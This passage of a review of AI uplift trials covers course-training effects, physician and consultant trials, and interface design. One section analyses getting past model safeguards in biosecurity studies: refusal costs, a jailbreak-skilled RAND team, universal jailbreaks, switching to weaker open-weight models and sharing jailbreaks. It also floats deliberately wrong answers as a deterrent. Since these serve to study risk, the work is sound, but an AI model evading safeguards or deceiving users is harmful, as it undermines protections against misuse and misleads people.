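Researchers can change people's skill directly by training them, which they can't do by studying usage logs, but they can measure the training's effect only if comparable people go without it. Hong and colleagues gave everyone in their laboratory trial a four-hour course so that participants would start with a similar familiarity with LLMs. Because everyone took the course, the trial can't measure its effect. The course covered prompt engineering, image tools, having a model read documents, and guarding against hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

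Because both arms took the course, the trial measured uplift among people with four hours of training. It can't show whether people would have gained less with no training or more with forty hours. Many participants with LLMs apparently never uploaded an image, even though the course taught them to. Hong and colleagues suggest stronger and more frequent training in future trials, but if every participant took the stronger course, those trials couldn't measure its effect either.

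### Crossing training with access

To measure what training does to uplift, researchers need four groups: untrained people without AI, untrained people with it, and the same two groups again with training. Suppose they assign novices at random and get these success rates, which are invented:

| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10% | 27% | 17 points |
| Trained | 12% | 40% | 28 points |

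Training raises uplift from 17 to 28 percentage points, an increase of 11 points. This increase is the interaction term, measured here in percentage points instead of as a ratio of odds ratios.

In a trial with only two of these groups, the measured uplift would depend on who takes the course. It would be 17 points if nobody does, 28 if everybody does, and 30 if only the treatment arm does (40% versus 10%). Those 30 points consist of 17 from AI access alone, 2 from the course's effect on people without AI, and an extra 11 from combining the two, but a reader couldn't work out this split from the total alone.

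With these rates, the four-group design would need about 1,600 people for an 80% chance of detecting the 11-point difference between the two uplifts, whereas about 160 would be enough to detect the 17-point uplift among the untrained. Giving everyone AI and randomising only the course would take about 400 people. This would estimate the 13-point gap between 27% and 40%, but it can't show how much of that gap the course would have produced without AI.

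That last part matters because a course on using AI can also teach the subject. Suppose one exercise has trainees ask a model why a batch of cells died. They practise asking follow-up questions, but they also learn about contamination, which they can later use without a model. In the example, this kind of learning could account for the rise from 10% to 12%. It counts as uplift in a trial that trains only the treatment arm, but it can shrink uplift in a trial that trains everyone, because the controls already know some of what a model would have told them.

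Using four groups doesn't completely solve this problem. A trainee may learn a technical term that is useless on its own but lets them ask a model a much better question, and that benefit would appear in the 11 points along with any gain in prompting skill. To remove it, researchers would have to give the "untrained" groups an equally long course that covers the same biology but leaves out the AI techniques. Hong and colleagues limited leakage more simply, by using generic "biology-adjacent" scenarios and no examples from the study. As a result, participants never practised on anything close to the tasks they would face.

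### Consultants with half an hour of training

One large experiment randomised the training itself. Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a working paper from September 2023 that was later published in *Organization Science*. The model was GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, so the results no longer show what current AI can do, but they are still useful evidence of how a short course affects people's behaviour.

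The researchers gave 385 of the consultants a set of 18 product development questions that GPT-4 could handle well, such as proposing shoes for a neglected market and writing a press release. The other 373 had to recommend which of a fictitious company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. BCG and the researchers had designed this second task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant just pasted in the materials. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a course on prompting.

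BCG's own account, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), describes the course, which lasted about 30 minutes. Trainees heard about best practices, saw them applied to a sample task, and then tried them with GPT-4. Those about to do the brand task also saw an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning, and the trainers warned them not to rely on it heavily for such problems.

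| Outcome | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product questions: quality, on a scale of 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Product questions: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Product questions: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand task: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand task: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand task: coherence of the argument, on a scale of 1 to 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

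On the product questions, access to GPT-4 alone raised quality by 1.31 points, and the course added another 0.18 (P = 0.014). Dell'Acqua and colleagues take the added gain as evidence that the course was important, though it was less than a seventh of the gain from access alone. When shoe design specialists regraded all the answers, the gap between trained and untrained users was slightly smaller and only borderline significant.

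It isn't clear whether that gain came from better prompts. Candelon and colleagues found that consultants who changed GPT-4's drafts more tended to get lower grades, by around 17 percentile points for each additional 10% of divergence. A course could therefore have raised quality by leading people to edit the drafts less. The study platform recorded every prompt and reply, so researchers could check by comparing the unedited drafts that trained and untrained users received.

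On the brand task, trained users did 10.6 points worse than untrained ones. The difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level (P = 0.08), and a rough 95% interval runs from 22 points worse to 1 point better. The trial doesn't prove that training was harmful, but it is good evidence that this course didn't fix the problem, since a large benefit lies well outside the interval.

Without AI, 84% of consultants found the right brand, compared with 71% of those using GPT-4. On balance, about one in six of those who would have been right without GPT-4 were wrong when they used it. Among trained users, the figure was more than one in four.

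Candelon and colleagues suspect that the course made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. The time data fit this explanation. Trained users spent almost five minutes less on the brand task than untrained users did, a statistically significant difference. On the product questions they were, if anything, slightly slower, so the course hadn't just made them faster at operating the tool. They seem to have put less effort into the task they had been warned about. Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that consultants who used AI on this task would "kind of switch off their brains" and follow the recommendation.

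The brand task was a single problem with a single right answer, so something peculiar to it could have produced the result. Also, no group took the course and then worked without AI. The course itself gave trainees more practice on a problem very similar to the real one. Everyone first solved this practice problem without AI, and the trainees then went through it again with GPT-4. The extra practice should have helped them, but it could have hurt if GPT-4 gave a convincing answer and they concluded that they could trust it with this kind of work.

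Graders who did not know the correct recommendation also scored each argument for coherence, based on how clear and persuasive it was. Both groups with GPT-4 scored higher than the group without it, including among people who had picked the wrong brand. A manager would therefore have had more trouble spotting the mistakes in memos written with GPT-4.

### Better checking and more reliance can look the same

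A course can improve someone's results in three ways. They may ask better questions, so the right answer appears in the chat more often. They may get better at checking which answers are right. Or they may just accept more of what the model tells them.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice. It adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice" and to act on the difference. By that standard, people get better at checking advice only if they follow more of the correct advice and less of the incorrect advice. Someone who follows more of both relies on AI more but is no better at telling them apart.

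The formula used earlier, score = *m* × *k* + (1 − *m*) × *r*, shows why this is hard to see in a trial's results. Let *f* be the share of wrong answers that the user follows, and suppose users who ignore a wrong answer get the question right on their own half the time. Then *r* = (1 − *f*) × 0.5. The rates below are invented.

| Effect of the course | Right answers kept (*k*) | Wrong answers followed (*f*) | Score if the model is right 60% of the time | Score if the model is right 20% of the time |
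|---|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 50% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Better checking | 60% | 40% | 48% | 36% |
| More reliance | 70% | 70% | 48% | 26% |
| General suspicion | 30% | 30% | 32% | 34% |

For the better checkers on the easier task, for example, the score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.48.

On tasks that the model usually gets right, better checking and more reliance both raise the score from 40% to 48%, so the two courses would look equally good in a trial that used only such tasks. On tasks that the model usually gets wrong, better checking raises the score and more reliance lowers it. The BCG results look like the "more reliance" row, with a small gain where GPT-4 was strong and an apparent loss where it was weak. In the bottom row, a course that only teaches people to distrust the model raises the score a little on the harder task but lowers it by more on the easier one.

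In biology uplift trials, training could therefore raise uplift on some steps of a project and lower it on others. A course that made Hong and colleagues' participants trust the models more might have helped them with cell culture but hurt them with molecular cloning, where the models were often wrong. Because a person has to succeed at both to finish, the overall effect could be positive or negative.

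### Physicians with twenty hours of training

Other researchers have trained people for much longer. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial with licensed physicians in Pakistan that ran from December 2024 to May 2025. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), required at least ten hours of training in using GPT-4o, prompt engineering and evaluating the model's output. According to the Lahore University of Management Sciences, where some of the researchers work, participants completed 20 hours, including instruction on recognising when the AI is wrong.

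After the course, the researchers randomly assigned 60 physicians to diagnose written cases using conventional resources, with or without GPT-4o. Each had 75 minutes for up to six cases. Among the 58 who finished, those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average and those without it scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). The two groups took about the same time per case.

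That is far more than the 2 points that Goh and colleagues found among American physicians who used GPT-4 without training, and the course may explain the difference. Qazi and colleagues conclude that their result underscores the need for AI education. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a later trial of a voice-based assistant, also describes recent work as suggesting that benefits may be stronger when physicians get AI-literacy training along with the model.

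But Qazi and colleagues trained both groups, so their trial can't test this. It does provide a sound estimate of the effect of access among trained physicians. Any medicine they learned on the course doesn't bias that estimate, because the controls took the course too.

Comparing the two trials doesn't support the conclusion either. Both graded physicians on much the same elements of diagnostic reasoning. In Pakistan, trained physicians with GPT-4o averaged 71%, while in the United States, untrained physicians with GPT-4 had a median of 76%. Uplift was larger in Pakistan because physicians without AI scored only 43% there, compared with 74% in the United States, and so had more room to improve. The trials also used different models, and the cases may have been harder or the grading stricter in one than in the other, so the comparison can't show how much, if anything, the course contributed.

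Twenty hours of training also didn't close the gap between people with a model and the model alone. GPT-4o by itself scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians using it (confidence interval 5.5 to 17.5). Some physicians must have failed to get good answers from the model or to use the ones they got, even though they had been trained to do both.

The same group then tested trained physicians for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a summer 2025 trial with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI-literacy course. Some physicians received error-free recommendations and others received flawed ones, and all of them could choose whether to consult the model. Accuracy was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage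 points after adjustment.

Training of this length does not make people immune to a model's mistakes. But the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell from it whether the course helped. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points instead of 14, or they might have lost only 5 because they trusted the model less in the first place.

### What a course could teach

Teaching people to write better prompts seems relatively easy. *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025) compared three sets of prompting guidelines, following roughly 100 learners through three sessions before training and three after it. Both the learners' prompts and the overall quality of their conversations improved (P = 0.005 and P = 0.002). The study found no sign that any set worked better than the others.

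Those results compare the same people before and after training, so some or all of the improvement may have come from practice rather than the guidelines. The outcomes also cover only what happened in the chat, so they suggest that people learned to ask better questions, but not that they became better at judging or using the replies.

Prompting techniques also have limits, even when someone applies them perfectly. Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, tested two versions of an elaborate prompting method for medicine on three models and 36 clinical cases. The method helped the models choose diagnostic tests, which had been their weakest task, but had mixed and sometimes harmful effects on the other four tasks. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, found that being polite to a model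 or constraining its answers improved performance in some cases and lowered it in others, and that it was hard to predict which.

A course built around fixed formulas could therefore teach habits that don't help with the task at hand, or that stop helping when a new model comes out. It is probably safer to teach participants to supply the relevant context and specify what a complete answer looks like, because this gives the model information it would otherwise lack.

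Preventing over-reliance is harder, and the BCG trial suggests that a warning and one example of failure are not enough. Part of the reason may be that people can't tell from a general warning which answers to doubt. The consultants knew that GPT-4 could fail at problems like theirs, but it gave them a specific, well-argued recommendation that they had no particular reason to doubt.

Practice that includes the model's errors might work better. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that shows why it could. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong.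 Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the study can't show how much of the damage those suggestions caused. But a course in which the model gets every exercise right resembles that opening phase. Trainers could instead mix right and wrong answers in the exercises, have trainees decide which to accept, and then tell them where they were mistaken. Trainees would then practice telling right answers from wrong ones, whereas a course that showed only failures might push them towards the "general suspicion" in the table.

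Trainees also need a way to check an answer without relying on how convincing it sounds. The consultants could have read the interview notes and written down a provisional choice before seeing GPT-4's. They were well placed to do that, since 84% of the control group solved the problem unaided. Novices in a laboratory aren't well placed to judge a protocol by themselves. If they can't, a course would have to teach them enough of the subject to do so, and the researchers would then be measuring the effect of the subject teaching they had tried to keep out.

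Course designers can find out what a course changed by testing people afterwards on a mixture of good and bad advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial by the Pakistani group, has a suitable format. It gave 72 trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, put deliberate errors in three of the recommendations, and randomly assigned some of the physicians a nudge against over-reliance. Replacing the nudge with a course would show whether people who took the course keep good advice and reject bad advice. Searching the chat logs for right answers would show whether their questions had improved as well.

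## Refusals and the skill of getting past them

A user who asks a good question and could judge the reply still gets no help if the model refuses to answer. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, and some also filter such exchanges with separate classifiers. Jailbreak skill is the ability to get an answer anyway. It differs from prompting skill, since someone can be good at getting clear explanations from a chatbot without knowing how to get past a filter.

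In principle, skill at jailbreaking should change uplift wherever models refuse requests whose answers would have helped. The biosecurity trials have barely tested this. One included a single team chosen for this skill, another relied on participants' notes to gauge ease of access, and a third ran with the filters off.

### What a refusal costs

How much a refusal sets a user back depends on what they do next. If they give up, they lose the answer. If they keep trying and succeed, they lose only time. If they turn to a search engine, a textbook or another model, the loss depends on how much worse the answer they find there is than the one they were refused, which may be a lot or not at all. Jailbreak skill lets a user get the refused answer after some delay, and more skill shortens the delay.

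The four steps from earlier (asking, answering, judging and acting) give a rough way to price this. Suppose a user has to get through all four to succeed with the model's help, and that anyone who fails at a step still has the same chance as a person without AI. Then

uplift = asking × answering × judging × acting × (1 − *b*),

where each word stands for the probability of getting through that step, and *b* is the success rate without AI. The last factor is there because some of the people the model helps would have succeeded anyway. The rates below are invented, with *b* set at 10%. "Answering" falls below 100% only when the model refuses and the user never gets past the refusal.

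| User | Asking | Answering | Judging | Acting | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled, a fifth of requests refused | 60% | 80% | 50% | 80% | 17.3 points |
| Unskilled, no refusals | 60% | 100% | 50% | 80% | 21.6 points |
| Skilled, a fifth of requests refused | 90% | 80% | 90% | 80% | 46.7 points |
| Skilled, no refusals | 90% | 100% | 90% | 80% | 58.3 points |

A 20% refusal rate cuts the unskilled user's uplift from about 22 points to 17, and would cut the skilled user's from about 58 to 47. Both lose a fifth of their uplift, which is 4.3 points for the unskilled user and 11.7 for the skilled one. Getting past refusals therefore adds almost three times as much uplift for the skilled user, because the unskilled user would fail to use most of the answers.

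This depends somewhat on assuming both users have the same 10% chance of success without AI. Someone who is good at judging answers about biology probably knows some biology, so they have less to gain from AI. But the skilled user still loses more unless they would succeed more than two thirds of the time without AI.

Two other simplifications in the table matter more. It uses the same refusal rate for both users, but people who know a subject ask more specific questions, and models may refuse those more often. It also assumes the task needs only one answer. If a project needs five, and the model has an independent 20% chance of refusing each, only about a third of users get all five. Real refusals aren't independent, because a user who gets past one can often get past the next, so the true figure would be higher.

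### RAND's teams in 2023

The earliest of the three trials, published by the research organisation RAND in January 2024, used models available in summer 2023. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked teams of three researchers to play malicious groups and plan a biological attack on paper. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could spend at most 80 hours on the task.

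RAND assigned three of its 12 main teams to each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had "LLM A", and one also had "LLM B" (RAND didn't name the models). RAND suggested that every team include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone with LLM experience. All teams received a two-page introduction to AI assistants, which included some guidance on jailbreaking.

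Experts in biology and in security scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The overall score was the geometric mean of the two ratings, which penalises uneven ratings. Teams with an LLM scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one (P = 0.64). The study was too small to detect differences of less than about 1 point.

Refusals affected how the teams worked. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most of its users told RAND that they went back to the internet, especially for biology. LLM B discussed the subject more readily, but its users spent time getting round its guardrails and then checking its answers. If this added 12 minutes to each of 100 questions, for example, it would have taken 20 of a team's 240 hours.

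Yet the teams with the more reluctant model did slightly better, averaging 3.64 compared with 2.96 for LLM B and 3.52 for the internet alone. None of these differences is statistically significant. One LLM B team said it had got the information it needed, but it received the lowest score of the 12 (1.98).

These results make sense if the models could offer little beyond what a web search provides. In that case, a user who is refused and turns to the internet loses little more than the time spent asking, and should do about as well as someone who had only the internet. Mouton and colleagues read the chat logs and found no output that gave the LLM teams a meaningful advantage.

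A refusal probably sets users back more now than it used to. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that non-experts with leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology task, compared with people using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Writing a protocol is a narrower task than planning an attack, but the result suggests that people now lose some help if a model refuses and they fall back on a search engine.

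### The team that was good with language models

RAND also ran three extra teams, all on the third scenario. Two had relevant operational experience but no substantial experience with LLMs or biology. RAND added the last team after seeing the main teams struggle to get help from the models. Its members were highly experienced with LLMs and proficient at jailbreaking, but had no background in biology or operations.

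| Team on the third scenario | Access | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Main team | Internet only | 3.57 |
| Main team | Internet and LLM A | 2.37 |
| Main team | Internet and LLM B | 3.24 |
| No AI or biology experience | Internet and LLM A | 2.12 |
| No AI or biology experience | Internet and LLM B | 1.25 |
| Skilled with LLMs | Internet and LLM B | 5.24 |

The skilled team's 5.24 was the highest score of all 15 teams, and exactly 2 points above the main team with the same model and scenario. Taken at face value, this would mean jailbreak skill matters far more than access to an LLM.

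The chat logs and the team's own account point instead to diligent reading of the academic literature, which Mouton and colleagues consider the main reason for the biology score. The team also didn't rely on jailbreaks or the model for the main tactics of its plan, and Mouton and colleagues conclude that jailbreaking expertise did not influence its performance.

The score is also hard to compare with the others. Because the team started and finished late, only four experts assessed its plan instead of eight, and the plan did not go through the formal adjudication, in which the experts discussed each plan and revised their scores. Adjudication lowered the other plans' scores by more than 0.5 points on average. Subtracting 0.5 would leave the skilled team with 4.74, below the best main team's 5.11.

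With that correction, the team no longer ranks first overall, but it still leads its own scenario, where the next best score was 3.57. The main team that scored 5.11 worked on a different scenario, which the experts considered the easiest biologically. The logs are therefore a better reason than the missing adjudication to doubt that jailbreak skill explains the result.

Even the logs can't rule out an indirect benefit, because people who waste less time on refusals have more time to read papers, and that wouldn't show up as information obtained from the model. RAND would have needed a similar team without an LLM to find out how well these people would have done without one. The inexperienced teams had no such comparison either, so their low scores show that they planned badly but don't show that the models failed to help them.

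### Did nine in ten participants find safeguards easy?

Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting dual-use information, meaning information with both legitimate and harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. In the body of the paper, they write that the same 89.6% "provided no indication of difficulty". The abstract implies that participants commented on the safeguards and found them easy to deal with, but the wording in the body means only that they didn't mention any trouble.

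The paper's body text is closer to what the researchers measured. An LLM annotator coded participants' notes and applied the label "jailbreak difficulty" to anyone who described struggling with refusals or safety filters. It labeled 10.4% of participants this way, and the 89.6% is everyone else. The questions participants were answering never mentioned safeguards, but one asked for cases where the model had been unhelpful, misleading or frustrating, so anyone who had struggled badly could have said so there. A participant who met one refusal and switched to another model may not have thought it worth writing down.

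A participant who didn't mention refusals may therefore have met none, got past them easily, found the answer elsewhere, or given up on a question. Only some of these outcomes mean that refusals caused little difficulty.

The annotator also applied the label "LLM refusal" to 24.7% of the treatment group and 22.1% of the control group. Controls weren't allowed to use LLMs, so the annotator must often have applied it to something other than a refusal during the task. The published codebook doesn't define the label. Nobody can run the same check on "jailbreak difficulty", because the annotator used that label only for the treatment group.

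The participants and their tasks would also have made refusals less of an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues describe their participants as ranging from STEM students to expert red teamers, who test models by trying to make them misbehave. A red teamer would know how to jailbreak a model despite being a novice in biology. Participants could also switch between several models, which takes no skill. Many of the questions concerned ordinary laboratory work, which rarely triggers safeguards, so jailbreaking skill can't matter much for them. Long-Form Virology did trigger many refusals in the scripted runs, but participants had the key paper for that task, so refusals may not have hindered them much.

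The same study has better evidence that safeguards left plenty of room for uplift. Participants with models scored far higher than controls on most task sets, which they couldn't have done if the models had refused most useful requests. Zhang and colleagues go further and claim that current safety techniques "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. To support that, they would have needed a third group using models without safeguards, to see how much more those participants could do. The query logs would also help, since researchers could count refusals and check how often the user later got an answer from the same model or another one.

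Zhang and colleagues also suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals, because a refusal is easy to recognise and prompts determined users to look elsewhere. Their trial did not compare the two. The idea is reasonable in theory, since a user who believes a false answer stops looking. But a legitimate researcher who asked a similar question could also be misled, which would harm them much more than an unnecessary refusal.

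### Trials with the safeguards removed

Researchers can take refusals out of the comparison by removing the safeguards. Hong and colleagues partly did this in their laboratory trial by running the models without safety classifiers. But classifiers are separate from the model, so a model without them may still refuse some requests because of its training.

A trial like this estimates uplift for people whom the filters don't stop, whether they get past the filters themselves, have help from someone else, or use a model without filters. It also makes a finding of little or no uplift easier to interpret. RAND's teams may have gained nothing from LLM A because it lacked useful information or because it refused too often. Testing a model without guardrails could have shown which, but RAND didn't do this. Hong and colleagues can largely rule out filters as the reason for the small and uncertain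 uplift they found.

Such a trial can't show how much uplift the safeguards would have prevented, or which users they would have stopped. It also doesn't give an upper limit on uplift, because uplift still depends on the participants' skill in asking questions, judging the answers and acting on them. In the table, the unskilled user gains 21.6 points with no refusals, less than half of what the skilled user gains with a fifth of requests refused.

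Testing with harmless tasks can also hide the effect of filters. Researchers have good reasons to use low-risk materials, but the filters might have let most requests about them through. Removing the filters would then change little in the trial, even if they would block a large share of requests in a real attempt to cause harm.

To measure how much refusals reduce users' success, researchers would need three groups: one with only the internet, one with a safeguarded model, and one with the same model without safeguards. The reduction is the difference in success rates between the last two groups. With the rates in the table, unskilled users would succeed 27.3% of the time with safeguards and 31.6% without them. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 3,500 people across the two groups. For skilled users, the rates would be 56.7% and 68.3%, and about 530 people would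 be enough.

Most uplift trials recruit novices, the group in which an effect of safeguards is hardest to detect. A trial could find no significant difference between safeguarded and unsafeguarded models among novices even if the safeguards made a substantial difference for more skilled people. Testing whether jailbreak skill changes uplift would be even harder, because researchers would have to measure that skill before the trial and then check whether refusals reduced uplift less for people who had more of it.

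### How much skill it takes, and whose

The effort needed to get past safeguards has risen quickly for some models. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute search for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. They have found one in every system tested, but for biological misuse the search took about 40 times as long for one model as for another released six months earlier. According to the UK government's announcement of the findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time rose from minutes to several hours. The institute notes that the increase applies only to certain models and kinds of request.

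Several hours of expert time is hard to convert into an estimate for novices, who might need weeks or never succeed. But the experts were looking for a method that works on many requests, and a user with one question may need much less time.

Protection also still varies widely between developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, compared four leading models and found that the cost of defeating their safeguards differed more than a hundredfold. For two of the models, it found no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000.

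A refused user can look for a less protected model instead of trying to defeat a well-protected one. If a second model answers three quarters of the requests that the first one refuses, the skilled user's loss from refusals falls from 11.7 points to 2.9, without any jailbreak skill. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute cites external estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in late 2025. For many tasks, then, strong safeguards on the best model may leave a determined user with a model that is a few months behind, rather than with no help from AI.

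Users can also rely on other people's skill. Finding a universal jailbreak may take an expert, but once it is found, people without that expertise may be able to use it. If an expert spends eight hours finding one and 100 people use it, that is less than five minutes of the expert's time per user. A team may need only one skilled member, and RAND suggested making up its main teams this way. A trial that measures only each participant's own jailbreak skill could therefore underestimate how easily people with the right contacts or enough money would get answers.

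However, sharing a jailbreak helps with only one of the four steps. It can take the unskilled user in the table from about 17 points to 22, but no further, because it doesn't help them judge the answers or carry out the work. Someone else's jailbreak is most useful to people who know the subject well but can't get past the safeguards themselves, such as a trained biologist with little experience of AI.

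Sharing also has drawbacks for the people who do it. The more widely a method spreads, the more likely the developer is to hear of it and block it. A method that stays within a small group may last longer, but it reaches fewer people. Developers can update the safeguards on a model they host, but not on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Someone planning an attack also takes a risk by asking strangers for help.

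## How the design of a chat interface changes what users get

Even when a model doesn't refuse, the uplift users get from it depends on the chat interface. For example, one interface might wait for the user to describe the problem, while another running the same model asks about it. Good design can do part of what a skilled user would otherwise do, so the same person can get different uplift from the two interfaces. However, most of the controlled comparisons below measured whether users liked a design, and only a few measured whether they got more right answers.

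The table lists the main design choices, the step each one mainly helps (asking, answering, judging or acting) and the skill it can replace.

| Design choice | Step it mainly helps | Skill it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| The model asks clarifying questions | Asking | Knowing which details to mention |
| Software expands a short request into a full prompt | Asking | Framing the request |
| The model compares its answer with the user's | Judging | Following up and looking for mistakes |
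| The user can send images or live video | Asking | Describing what they see in technical terms |
| The model speaks its instructions | Acting | Switching between reading and working |
| The model shows how sure it is | Judging | Guessing which answers to doubt |
| Several models answer side by side | Answering and judging | Picking the right model and spotting errors |

Even with these features, a chat window leaves the user to carry out the work, unlike an interface in which the model acts by itself.

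### When the model asks the questions

Many of Bean and colleagues' participants left out details that mattered, but a model can ask for them.

In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) at Google tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash to ask users for missing details and called the result "Wayfinding AI". 130 US adults, none of them health professionals, discussed a health question of their own with both this version and the unmodified model, in random order and without knowing which was which. The tuned model asked a clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the unmodified one. Conversations about the cause of a symptom averaged 4.96 turns with the tuned model and 3.29 with the unmodified one.

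Participants found the tuned model more helpful and better tailored to their situation. But they were neutral about which model was more efficient, which had helped them more to reach their goal, and which they would choose next time. Participants brought their own questions, so there was no answer key, and the study can't show whether they got more accurate information. The layout changed along with the model's behaviour, since the Wayfinding version put its questions in one column and its answer so far in another.

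The researchers had adopted that layout because, in an earlier round of interviews, only one of ten participants directly answered the questions the model scattered through its long replies. One participant thought they were rhetorical. In another round, a prototype asked questions for several turns before answering anything, and all ten participants responded. Good questions therefore help only if users notice them, and newer models can still make them easy to miss. In an example from *CARE-Bench* (2026), ChatGPT-5.5 replied to a dizzy user with a long mix of self-care advice and emergency warnings, and put the most important question at the end.

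Asking clarifying questions may also make models less accurate. Sayres and colleagues cite one study in which models performed worse when told to ask such questions, and another in which models did much worse when they got the same information over several turns instead of all at once. The details a model learns by asking may outweigh that loss, but satisfaction ratings can't show whether they do.

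*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that benchmarks built on complete, tidy cases don't test whether models ask the key questions first, and proposes testing for this. A trial could reuse Bean and colleagues' scenarios and randomly assign participants to a version of one model that asks questions or a version that doesn't. If about 34% of users name a relevant condition without the questions, detecting a rise to 44% would take around 740 people.

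### Whether the user can answer

With clarifying questions, users don't need to know which details to mention, but they still need to know the answers. Most people can say when a headache started, but a laboratory novice may not be able to tell whether cells look healthy.

*Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested two interfaces with fourteen physicians, who asked questions of a hospital database in plain language while a model turned the questions into database queries. Each physician used both interfaces. One answered every question in isolation, and the other could take follow-up questions, suggest next steps and ask for clarification, which the physicians were mostly able to give. On a standard usability questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, the conversational interface averaged 85.9 and the other 68.2.

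In the chat logs, which also covered two pilot studies, the model asked for clarification after 24.8% of the questions that users wrote themselves, but after only 1.8% of those that the researchers had fully specified in advance. A benchmark made up of fully specified questions can therefore miss how often a model needs clarification. Of the clarification exchanges, 64.3% depended on medical or database knowledge, such as which patients should count as having a condition. A single round was enough in 36 of 42 cases. Someone without medical knowledge might have needed more rounds, or guessed.

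Physicians who knew less about database queries tended to report slightly larger gains in usability, but the correlation was weak (−0.29, P = 0.32). With 14 people, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 0.3, so less skilled users could have gained much more or somewhat less than more skilled ones. The study measured how usable people found the system, not whether they retrieved the right data. The simpler interface also didn't allow follow-up questions, so it was more limited than an ordinary chatbot, which probably made the difference in usability between the two interfaces larger.

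### Guided prompts

Software can fill in the details missing from a request and let the user correct them, instead of asking the user questions. Peng (2026), in *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer*, tested a tool that expands a one-sentence request into a specification with eight parts, including purpose, audience, method and tone. Fifty people tried it on tasks they chose, with their usual AI model. With the expanded prompts, they needed an average of 1.62 rounds of conversation instead of 4.05, and their satisfaction rose from 3.16 to 4.04 on a five-point scale. About four in five changed no more than two of the eight parts.

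Peng is affiliated with the company behind the tool, and none of the studies covered here independently replicates the result. Fewer rounds would help users who got what they needed sooner, but not those who stopped too early because the first answer looked polished. The tool also has to guess the context. When GPT-4 secretly rewrote image prompts in Jahani and colleagues' experiment, wrong guesses of this kind removed more than half of the better model's advantage. Peng's users could see and correct the guesses, which should help when they know what they want, but a novice in cell culture might not recognise a wrong assumption about the cell type.

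Peng also ran structured prompts through three models and had a fourth model grade the output from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had done worst with plain one-sentence prompts, gained about 1.0 point, and a Claude model that had done best gained 0.2. The Claude model had little room to gain because scores with structured prompts were close to 5, though its smaller gain also fits the idea that prompting matters less as models improve.

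### A structured exchange for physicians

The most informative trial on interface design, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), measured the quality of people's answers. Physicians in an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues had gained only 2 points from plain GPT-4, and Everett, Bunning and colleagues set out to improve on that result. The two trials shared several researchers and used the same cases and scoring.

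Researchers customised GPT-4 only by giving it standing instructions. The customised model analysed the case, compared its diagnoses with the physician's, criticised both, and invited discussion. Seventy US physicians took part between December 2024 and January 2025, and each had an hour to work through up to six cases. The researchers randomly assigned sessions to one of two orders. In one, 27 physicians saw the model's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians wrote down their answers first, then pasted them in along with the case.

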